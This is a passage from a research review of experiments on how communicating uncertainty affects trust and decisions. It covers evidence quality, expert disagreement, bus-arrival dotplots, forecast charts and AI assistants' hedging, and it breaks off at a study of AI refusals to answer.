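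Telling people that evidence is weak can also change what they intend to do. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, a report of two trials, people told that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted the information less than people told it was high quality. They also thought eye protection less effective and, in the first trial, were less inclined to wear it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States that combined warnings about the evidence with a margin of error. Either kind of uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge in cases. In Norway, adding the margin of error to a plain-language warning lowered trust in the information, but the drop in the American trial was smaller and not significant.

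### When experts disagree

In the first experiment by Schneider and colleagues, disagreement among experts lowered trust no more than a lack of data did. This is surprising because disagreement has generally done more harm than other kinds of uncertainty in other studies. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty they used: gaps in knowledge, imprecise measurement, the provisional nature of all science, and disagreement. Most of the harm to credibility and beliefs came from the experiments on disagreement, none of which found a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

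That contrast relies on counting which experiments found an effect, and small experiments miss small effects. Van der Bles and Kerr each had to pool samples to detect the slight loss of trust in a number that comes with a range. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had a negative effect for climate change but not for the labelling of genetically modified food. Across experiments, the average effect of disagreement on credibility is small and not clearly different from zero.

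The damage can be much greater when people hear the disagreement directly from the sources. In an experiment about whether a medicine works, *Conflictive Uncertainty* compared sources that contradicted each other with sources whose information was ambiguous. On a 100-point credibility scale, people rated the conflicting sources 38 and the ambiguous ones 49. When the sources were doctors, the ratings were 51 and 62. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation.

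Two doctors who both say that a medicine helps between 40% and 80% of patients can both be right, but if one says 40% and the other says 80%, at least one of them is wrong, and a patient who can't tell which has reason to trust each a little less. A health authority that reports a dispute among experts, however, may be describing the state of knowledge accurately. This could explain why a single sentence about disagreement did no special harm in Schneider's experiment, though nobody seems to have compared the two situations directly.

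### What a small average can hide

The most recent meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies that compared communicating uncertainty with not doing so. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

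But some studies compared uncertain messages with ones that claimed certainty, while others compared them with ones that left uncertainty out. Most also used invented communicators, whom participants had no history of trusting. The questions vary widely too. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

An average near zero can also come from people reacting in opposite ways. In earlier American research that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 25% to 49% of people thought a range made an agency seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought it made the agency seem dishonest or incompetent. Suppose trust rises by half a standard deviation among 30% of readers, falls by a full standard deviation among 15%, and stays the same among the rest. The average change is zero, even though 45% of readers trust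 the source more or less than they did before.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found opposite reactions of this kind and could predict who would have them. They first asked Americans about their beliefs on vaccine safety (601 people) or extreme weather (1,001 people). Each person then read a claim that might or might not fit their beliefs, such as that hurricanes had, or had not, become more frequent in the United States since 1900. Half the messages also said that the evidence was uncertain and explained why.

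People trusted a claim that matched their beliefs less when it came with uncertainty, and trusted an unwelcome claim more. Let $z$ be how well the claim fitted a person's beliefs, in standard deviations above or below the average. In the weather study, the change in trust in the information from adding uncertainty was about

$$0.02 - 0.40z$$

standard deviations. For someone with an average fit ($z = 0$) the effect was almost nothing. For someone who found the claim congenial ($z = 1$) trust fell by 0.38, and for someone who found it unwelcome ($z = -1$) it rose by 0.42. A study that reported only the average would have concluded that uncertainty made no difference.

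This pattern held whether the message said that hurricanes had increased or that they hadn't, so it was not limited to climate sceptics. In the vaccine study, the pattern appeared when the message denied a link between COVID-19 vaccines and facial paralysis but not when it reported one, possibly because that part of the study had too few people with strong views.

Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern with migration figures, perhaps because the messages were different. The claims about vaccines and hurricanes directly supported or challenged what people had just said they believed. A net migration figure of 101,000 doesn't contradict the view that immigration is good for Britain or the view that it is bad, so neither side has much reason to welcome uncertainty about it.

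A health authority that admits uncertainty may therefore gain some trust from sceptics and lose some from supporters. It can also make its message less convincing to supporters. People who thought vaccines were safe were more likely to suspect a link with facial paralysis when the message denying the link mentioned uncertainty, even though they trusted that message less.

### Persuading people now and keeping their trust

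Being open about drawbacks can likewise raise trust while making a message less persuasive. Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read about a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

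Trust and persuasion conflict in some cases but not others. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. The two kinds of message about vaccines led to similar intentions to get vaccinated. The persuasive message about nuclear power led to stronger support for it than the balanced message did, but readers trusted the information less. People who already held negative or neutral views consistently trusted the balanced messages more. Because those messages included other things besides uncertainty, the experiments can't show how much of the extra trust came from admitting doubt.

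An authority that makes a confident claim may lose more trust than it gained if the claim later proves wrong. Batteux and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave people one of two versions of a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked. One version gave a single figure, and the other gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. People then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had been told about the uncertainty at the start.

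Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, also found that admitting uncertainty protected trust after a reversal. Their 800 participants read a fictitious health authority statement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, which new evidence then overturned. In both experiments the first claim turned out to be wrong, and that is when admitting uncertainty is most likely to help. Whether sounding certain helps the speaker depends on how often the claims fail and whether anyone notices, as it did with the confident advisers whose guesses people could check.

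People who already distrust an authority sometimes attribute their distrust to missing information. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that important information had been missing. People are not always good judges of why they hold an opinion, and some may have given this reason because it seemed more respectable than others. Still, a survey of trusting BBC readers would largely miss this group.

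Most of the experiments on ranges measured trust once, minutes after a single message, so they cannot show how trust would change if a statistics office published ranges every month. The pooled estimate in the survey experiments by van der Bles and colleagues was a loss of 0.03 standard deviations, which a single experiment could hardly detect. If every monthly release lowered trust by that much, the total after five years would be 1.8 standard deviations, a very large loss. If readers got used to the ranges after the first few, the total might stay near 0.03. Trust might also rise, because readers who had seen ranges all along would be less surprised when the office revised a figure.

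## Uncertainty on dashboards and sensor displays

People see some figures far more often than the monthly unemployment rate. A commuter may check a bus app twice a day, and a dieter may step on the scales every morning. People glance at these displays, often while doing something else, and have nobody to ask what a number means. But they look many times, and they often see how things turned out. In the weight-guessing experiments, confident advisers lost their advantage once people could check the answers, so regular users may come to prefer a display that shows uncertainty.

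The kind of uncertainty also matters, because people can easily notice a wrong prediction but may mistake an imprecise measurement for a real change. If a bus app shows 10 minutes and the bus comes in 7, the rider sees that the prediction was wrong. Someone using a bathroom scale rarely has a better scale to check it against.

### Twenty equally likely buses

OneBusAway, an app that riders use in Seattle and several other cities, gives each bus a single predicted arrival time. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 172 of its users, recruited through social media and mailing lists. Of the information the app didn't provide, these riders most wanted to know the chance that a bus's displayed status was correct. One complained of a bus that was "perpetually 9 minutes away" while others went past. To decide how far to trust a prediction, expert users checked how recently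 the app had updated it.

Kay and his colleagues designed a display for phones called a quantile dotplot, which turns a prediction into a small number of equally likely outcomes. With 20 dots, it works like this:

1. A statistical model estimates how likely the bus is to arrive at each moment. The researchers fitted theirs to about two weeks of real arrivals in Seattle.
2. The app divides that distribution into 20 slices, each containing 5% of the probability. The slices are narrow around the likeliest times and wide elsewhere.
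3. It places one dot in the middle of each slice. If $F(t)$ is the chance that the bus has come by time $t$, dot number $i$ goes at the time when $F(t) = (i - 0.5)/20$.
4. It stacks dots that fall close together, so tall columns mark the likeliest times.

The app could instead draw 20 arrival times at random from the model, but the picture might then look quite different from one draw to the next.

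A hypothetical bus might look like this, with times rounded to the minute:

| Minutes from now | Dots | Share of dots up to this time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | ● | 5% |
| 8 | ●● | 15% |
| 9 | ●●● | 30% |
| 10 | ●●●● | 50% |
| 11 | ●●● | 65% |
| 12 | ●●● | 80% |
| 13 | ●● | 90% |
| 15 | ● | 95% |
| 18 | ● | 100% |

An ordinary app would show this bus as "10 minutes". A rider who reaches the stop in exactly 10 minutes will miss it six times in 20, assuming riders can still catch a bus that arrives in the same minute they do. Someone with an important meeting can count one dot from the left and arrive in 8 minutes, which leaves a one in 20 chance of missing the bus. Someone with no plans might accept a three in 20 chance and arrive in 9 minutes.

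In an online experiment, 541 people, 90% of them already OneBusAway users, used four displays to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within 10 minutes. When the true answer was 50%, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or a smooth curve, and 16 with a row of 50 stripes. People can recognise up to about five objects without counting them, which may be why 20 dots worked better than 100.

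People were also more confident in their estimates with 20 dots, at 81 out of 100 compared with 73 for the next-best display. More confident people tended to make smaller errors only with 20 dots, and even then the correlation was weak (−0.18). This was confidence in their own reading of the chart, not trust in the app. But they found the dots less attractive than the curve, rating them 43 out of 100 against 66. All four displays showed uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether showing it changed how people felt about the app.

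### Deciding when to leave

In a follow-up experiment, *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared displays of uncertainty with a single arrival time. It analysed the choices of 408 Americans who decided up to 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. After each decision they saw whether they had caught the bus. They earned or lost coins, which the researchers converted into real money. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop.

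By the end, people who saw 50 dots were making choices worth an average of 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only an arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. People with the better displays improved with practice, while those who saw only an arrival time improved very little. Apparently, seeing the outcomes was not enough to teach them how far off the predictions could be.

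Twenty dots did slightly less well than 50, and the payoffs suggest a possible reason. In the brunch scenario, staying home one more minute gained a rider 22 coins if the bus had still not come: 8 for television and 14 for a minute less at the stop. Missing the bus cost about 28 coins for every minute until the next one, half for the wait and half for the lost brunch. If the next bus was 20 minutes behind, the loss was about 560 coins. Staying was then worthwhile only while the chance of the bus coming in the next minute was below

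$$\frac{22}{560} \approx 4\%.$$

Each of 20 dots represents 5%, which is too coarse for this decision, while each of 50 represents 2%.

Instead of a picture, some people got a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as 20 dots. A sentence with an 85% chance was little better than giving no uncertainty, perhaps because people treated 85% as close to certain. This fits the snow experiments, in which the odds referred to the exact event that students had to guard against. A designer who can display only one probability has to guess which one will suit the user's decision.

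The researchers also removed the real app's label showing how late a bus is running. In pilot tests, some people had treated the label as a sign of how uncertain the prediction was, although the model had already taken the delay into account. Like the experts who checked when the app had last updated, these people knew the predictions were uncertain and looked for clues about how much.

### Who gets the blame for a missed bus

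Neither bus experiment measured trust in the app, so the closest evidence is the comments that Kay and colleagues collected. Most people liked the idea of seeing the uncertainty. Some, who tended to find the app consistently accurate, said that single times were enough. A few actively did not want the information. Five of them feared having to take responsibility for a wrong decision, whereas now they could "just blame the app". This kind of objection hasn't come up with doctors or statisticians.

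If that reaction is common, showing the odds could protect an app from blame, because a rider who accepted a three in 20 chance of missing the bus has less reason to complain. But some riders may prefer an app that decides for them, even if they end up angry with it. Five comments are too few to tell how many riders feel this way, and Fernandes and colleagues left the question of blame to future studies in real use.

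### A pound gained overnight

Body weight goes up and down during the day as people eat and drink, so two readings from a perfect scale can differ without any change in body fat. Suppose someone's underlying weight is steady, but each morning's reading strays from it at random with a standard deviation of one pound. The difference between two mornings' readings then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 pounds, and the scale will show a gain or loss of at least a pound about 48% of the time. The average readings from two separate weeks would differ by that much only about 6% of the time.

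A scale that displays weight to a decimal place doesn't show how much weight fluctuates. Someone who expects a steady reading may think a random rise means that their diet has failed or that the scale is faulty. In *There's No Such Thing As Gaining a Pound*, Kay, Morris and colleagues (2013) surveyed people about their scales and found that those who better understood how much weight fluctuates trusted their scale more.

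The bus papers cite this result as evidence that a better understanding of uncertainty improves trust, but the survey can't establish that. People who weigh themselves often may both learn how much their weight varies and grow to trust the scale. People with erratic scales may have good reason to distrust them. A better test would give some people a scale that displays a range or a weekly average and others an ordinary scale, then compare their trust after a few months.

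According to Kay and colleagues, Jung, Sirkin and Steinert (2015) gave drivers of electric cars either a single figure for the distance left in the battery or a shaded band that faded out towards the less likely distances. The band made drivers less anxious about running out of charge, whereas patients in the British diagnosis experiment worried more when the doctor mentioned uncertainty. Drivers already know that the distance depends on hills and traffic, so the band may have shown them how large a familiar risk was, while the doctor raised possibilities that some patients hadn't thought of.

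### Forty forecasts of the same epidemic

*Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found that 48 of 57 pandemic forecast charts showed uncertainty, whereas very few of the charts that Hullman counted did. Most of the 48 put an interval around the prediction, but 14 compared several models or scenarios. A chart that compares different teams' models can reveal disagreement among experts, the kind of uncertainty that other research has most often found to reduce credibility.

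Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)*, tested whether people trust a chart less when it shows multiple forecasts. They used real forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, four weeks ahead, but described the disease to participants only as "a type of disease". In the first experiment, 695 people each saw one type of chart for five different dates. One type drew a separate line for each of 24 to 44 forecasts, and another showed only their average. For each date, people marked the range of deaths they thought possible, rated the chart, and then learned how many people had died.

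The table gives results for four of the seven types of chart, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

| Chart | Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Person's range included the outcome | Surprise at the outcome (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 4.88 | 16% | 57 |
| Average with a 95% band | 4.96 | 37% | 53 |
| All the forecasts | 4.78 | 52% | 47 |
| Eight forecasts, chosen to show the spread | 4.72 | 60% | 38 |

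People trusted a chart of many conflicting lines about as much as a chart showing only their average as one smooth line. Trust was 0.10 points higher for the average, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 points in favour of the average to 0.2 in favour of the full set of lines. Showing all the lines may therefore reduce trust slightly, but is unlikely to reduce it by much.

The average-only chart was a much worse guide to the future. People who saw it drew ranges that usually missed the outcome, and they were more surprised by what happened. But the forecasters had done badly on most of the chosen dates, so the average might mislead people less in ordinary weeks. The group that saw eight forecasts was also younger and recruited later, although a second experiment with 389 people again found that the eight-forecast chart reduced surprise without a clear effect on trust.

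In an earlier study described by Zou and colleagues, people trusted charts of several forecasts less than an interval, even though the charts helped them predict what would happen. *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that trust rises as a chart includes more forecasts, with little further gain after six to nine, but that extreme forecasts can lower it. This makes it difficult for designers to decide whether to show an extreme forecast, which may be the one a hospital most needs to prepare for.

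An extreme forecast could lower trust because it looks like a mistake. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, people decided whether to buy blankets for alpacas before a possible frost. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave extra weight to the worst one. When most forecasts were close together, people relied mainly on that cluster and seemed to discount the outlier. The experiment measured decisions, so it doesn't show whether people also thought less of whoever published the chart.

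### Ten forecasts or one

During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published forecasts from more than 20 teams and a combined forecast based on their medians. The combined forecast of deaths was better calibrated than most of the individual models, but it did not show how much the teams disagreed. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested how leaving out this disagreement affects readers.

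In April 2021, researchers asked 309 Americans to advise hypothetical friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends would accept up to 300 new cases per 100,000 people. Before giving advice, participants saw ten teams' forecasts, the combined forecast, or both, and gave a range for the following week's cases.

| What people saw first | Average width of their range (cases per 100,000) | Advised sending the child to school |
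|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 | 37.5% |
| One combined forecast | 256 | 49.0% |
| Both | 305 | 55.4% |

Yang and her colleagues attribute the first group's caution to two unusually high forecasts among the ten. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both displays also saw those two forecasts and were the least cautious. The combined forecast may have helped them decide how seriously to take the outliers. The difference in caution between people who saw only the ten forecasts and people who saw only the combined forecast is also small enough to be due to chance.

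People who saw ten forecasts gave significantly wider ranges according to one statistical test, but a test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme answers, showed no difference. Most people may have responded alike, while a minority focused on the highest forecasts. In a second study, 316 people answered a question about flu vaccination. They gave wider ranges when the ten forecasts were sorted by uncertainty, which made the outliers stand out. Their advice hardly changed, with more than 90% in every group recommending the vaccine.

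Showing disagreement among forecasts did not clearly make the display seem less helpful. People who first saw ten forecasts rated its helpfulness 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the combined forecast, but the difference was not significant. Yang and colleagues did not ask about trust in the CDC.

People in the first study then saw the display they had missed, which changed their ranges but barely changed their advice. After seeing both, 36.5% of those who had started with ten forecasts recommended school, compared with 47.1% of those who had started with one. The opening screen of a dashboard may therefore matter more than anything users must click to see, and Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default.

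Matzen and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line that strong winds might bring down. Participants started with one wind forecast and could view up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, people looked at five or six on average. When each cost one cent, people were much more likely to decide from the first forecast alone, and they made worse decisions if that forecast was extreme. If a dashboard shows its uncertainty only after a click, the few seconds this takes may likewise deter many users.

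### Are chart makers right to worry?

The most common reason chart makers in Hullman's study gave for leaving uncertainty out was that it might confuse or overwhelm viewers. The bus riders' responses partly support this concern. More of them described feeling overwhelmed than found the new displays easy, and most of those who commented doubted they could use the displays while walking to a stop. Yet they read the probabilities well. They had a short tutorial first and took the survey sitting down, so the results may overstate how well the displays would work in everyday use.

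Viewers misread some displays of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues describe a hurricane study in which people expected more damage when the cone around the predicted path was wider, as if uncertainty about the path meant a stronger storm. Fernandes and colleagues mention people who saw a range for the day's high temperature and mistook its lower end for the overnight low. These misreadings are good reasons to test a design before publishing it. Leaving the uncertainty out can also mislead people. In the COVID-19 experiment, those who saw only an average were usually wrong about what could happen.

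About one in six of the chart makers who gave reasons didn't want their data to seem questionable. The COVID-19 experiment gives this worry little support, but *Vistrust* (2023) reports that complex charts about COVID-19 and crop disease can lower trust. A chart maker who adds ten lines to show uncertainty and loses readers' trust may blame the uncertainty when the clutter is the cause.

Nearly half had no uncertainty figures to show, a problem that readers' reactions can't solve. OneBusAway provided only single arrival times, so the researchers had to build their own model before they could draw any dots. A designer without a well-calibrated model might do better to leave the dots out, because made-up odds would mislead people who plan around them. In *Enthusiast Versus Antagonist*, Pinney, Carroll and Chew interviewed data experts in several industries who saw many benefits in showing uncertainty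 but faced constraints that limited their ability to do so.

Some of the people Hullman surveyed and interviewed thought that viewers trust charts by default and don't need to see the uncertainty. The COVID-19 experiment suggests they were right about trust. People rated the average-only chart as highly as the others, although it left them badly prepared. Audiences would punish its makers only if repeated surprises made them trust the chart less. Zou and colleagues collected ratings before each of five outcomes, so their data could show whether trust in the average-only chart fell faster than trust in the other charts.

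## How users respond when an AI assistant expresses doubt

An AI assistant answers in sentences, so it can express doubt in the same words as a doctor or a sports adviser. In most experiments, users rely less on an answer when the assistant expresses doubt about it. Whether this helps them depends on whether the answer was wrong and whether they have a better way to find the right one.

### "I'm not sure, but..." in medical answers

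*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later experiments. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions online. Of the participants, 114 worked without AI, mostly by searching the internet. The others also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the AI system's eight answers were wrong.

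One group saw an AI begin half its answers with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". Another saw it begin half its answers with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers that expressed no doubt.

| What the researchers measured | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
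| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Reliance: gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Accuracy: gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |

*Statistically significant difference from no doubt.

When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, users got an average of 5.8 questions right instead of 5.1. They also followed its answers less often and were less keen to use it. These results make sense for a system that was right only half the time. People without AI got 74.2% of the questions right and finished faster, so wanting to use this system less was reasonable.

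First-person doubt made people want to use the system less, though they did not think worse of its ability or honesty. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal doubt did not make people want to use the system less, but its effects on reliance and accuracy were also smaller and not significant. People who saw the first-person wording more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), which fits the finding that "I am not sure" hurts human advisers more than stated odds do.

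In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) gave 240 people AI predictions of health insurance costs. Telling them about the uncertainty made them rely less on the predictions, but modestly raised their satisfaction and how useful they found the system. Reliance fell more when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's information. This is a little odd, because people might have information the model lacks, but they can't predict random costs any better than it can.

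### What models know and what users think they know

Doubt is most useful on the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind AI assistants, often produce usable information about which answers those are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. Its 301 American participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer being right, and participants estimated the same probability after reading the model's explanation.

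When comparing a randomly chosen correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the correct answer a higher probability only 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. But people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% for the shortest). An assistant can therefore gain trust by writing more, without claiming to be certain.

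People did respond sensibly to the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if these words always matched the model's own probability by keeping only the cases in which they did. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Because this was a simulation, nobody used an assistant that consistently worked this way, and we don't know whether people would have learned to rely on its wording.

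Even in the matched cases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants had little expertise and went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants could search the internet when they doubted an answer. Doubt is much less useful to someone who has no better source and can't put off the decision.

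### Doubt about the reasoning

Some assistants show their step-by-step reasoning as well as the answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each asked an AI six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI followed its reasoning with a confident sentence, a hesitant one ("I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question") or neither.

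| Measure | Confident sentence | Neither | Hesitant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Reliance: accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

Compared with including neither sentence, including the hesitant one significantly lowered trust in both the answer and the system, while including the confident one significantly raised trust in the system. These effects were large relative to that of a real mistake. An error in the reasoning, such as placing Miami in California, lowered trust in the answer by 0.28 points, while the difference between the confident and hesitant sentences was 0.39 points.

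In the Miami example, the final answer was correct even when the reasoning contained an error. If that was true of all six questions, everyone who rejected an answer made a mistake, and the expression of doubt hurt users as well as the assistant. But in Kim's experiment, users should have rejected half the answers.

Users also can't tell from a warning about a whole answer which part to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions, again with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the most uncertain words shaded red.

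More detail did not make people more careful. The shaded words significantly raised agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on the AI's links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among people who saw no uncertainty. Accuracy (62% to 66%) and ratings of the system did not differ significantly among the four groups.

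Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were reliable. The shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. The designs also estimated and displayed uncertainty differently. Those differences, rather than the level of detail, could explain the results.

### Highlighting doubtful content or removing it

If a system can detect a doubtful claim, it could leave it out. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these options with 148 people, who each answered questions using AI-written text. Suppose the AI writes "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", and the part about Paris is doubtful. The researchers tested five versions:

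- the original sentence, with nothing marked
- the doubtful part highlighted in orange
- the reliable part highlighted in blue
- the doubtful part replaced by "[..]"
- the doubtful part made vague, so that he moved "to another country in the 1950s".

People trusted the AI more when the doubtful part was missing or vague than in the other versions, and thought the answers were about as good. The extra trust may have been deserved rather than a reward for hiding doubt, because the answers had also improved. Human fact-checkers had identified the false claims, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. A real system would miss some errors and remove some true statements.

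Vague answers are also less informative, which the trust ratings don't measure. "The 1950s" is more likely to be right than "1950", but it is less precise, like a forecast that lacks sharpness. Readers also can't look up a specific answer, such as "Paris", if the assistant never gives it.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found in *Highlight All the Phrases* that highlighting can also raise trust. In two experiments with 208 people in total, participants preferred answers in which colours showed how reliable every phrase was, trusted them more and found them easier to check than plain text. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because users may prefer marked errors to unmarked ones and still prefer not to see the errors at all. Do and Geyer mention earlier research in which people were confused that an AI highlighted its own mistakes and thought it should not show them.

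### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

Kim and colleagues put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters whether hedges are well placed, meaning on wrong answers rather than right ones.

In one study, 210 people in Britain read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it. The person can't see the AI's board. For each move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

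With the AI's original messages, people accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. When an exact description of the chosen piece was added, people accepted only 57% of the wrong moves and still accepted 79% of the right ones. The description helped by giving people something to check, and it didn't express any doubt.

Two more groups saw the same descriptions with some moves hedged. For one group, the researchers looked up which moves were wrong and hedged about half of them. For the other, they hedged moves where the AI's own estimates were spread over many pieces.

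| Hedges based on | Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| The right answers | Wrong, not hedged | 51% | 37% |
| The right answers | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| The AI's own estimates | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| The AI's own estimates | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| The AI's own estimates | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
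| The AI's own estimates | Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% is statistically significant, but the fall from 79% to 74% is not. So well-placed hedges helped people catch errors without clearly making them more suspicious of correct moves.

The evidence that misplaced hedges do harm is weaker. The fall from 87% to 49% is large, but it comes from 13 moves and the researchers did not test it separately. Across all the right moves, acceptance in this group fell by 18 points, which was not significant (p = 0.09). The fall from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves was not significant either.

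The direct comparison between the two kinds of hedging is more reliable. People accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones when hedges were well placed, but only 10 points more often when hedges were based on the AI's estimates, a significantly smaller gap. With descriptions alone, the gap was about 21 points, not significantly different from 10. The study therefore shows that well-placed hedges work better than poorly placed ones, but not that poorly placed hedges are worse than none.

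The AI's own hedges were hardly better placed than random ones. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The models in Steyvers's experiments were much better at telling their right answers to quiz questions from their wrong ones, so how well a model places its hedges may depend on the task.

Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% with hedges in Kim's study, although Poelitz and colleagues describe those hedges as reducing acceptance without improving accuracy. Even hedges that didn't indicate which answers were wrong could help in that study, because half the answers were wrong and people could look for better ones.

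A rough calculation shows when a hedge is worth adding. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right. If it is right, a hedge lowers the chance that the user makes the right decision by $a$. If it is wrong, the hedge raises that chance by $b$. The hedge then helps on average if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

In Kim's experiment, impersonal doubt lowered users' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. That makes $a$ 11.7 points and $b$ 15.2, so a hedge helps if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. With first-person doubt, the threshold is about 70%. In the puzzle study, $a$ is 38 and $b$ is 16, so the threshold is about 30%. About 31% of the moves that the AI's estimates flagged were right, so the benefits and harms of those hedges roughly cancelled out.

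These thresholds are imprecise, and they treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Asking an AI to check a correct move wastes a few seconds, while following wrong medical advice could be dangerous, which would justify more hedging. Still, the calculation suggests that the placement of hedges matters more as assistants improve, because if an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedges will mostly fall on correct answers.

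### When the assistant gives no answer

An assistant can also decline to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 Americans rate an AI's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of its remaining answers were true and half were false, and participants did not learn which.

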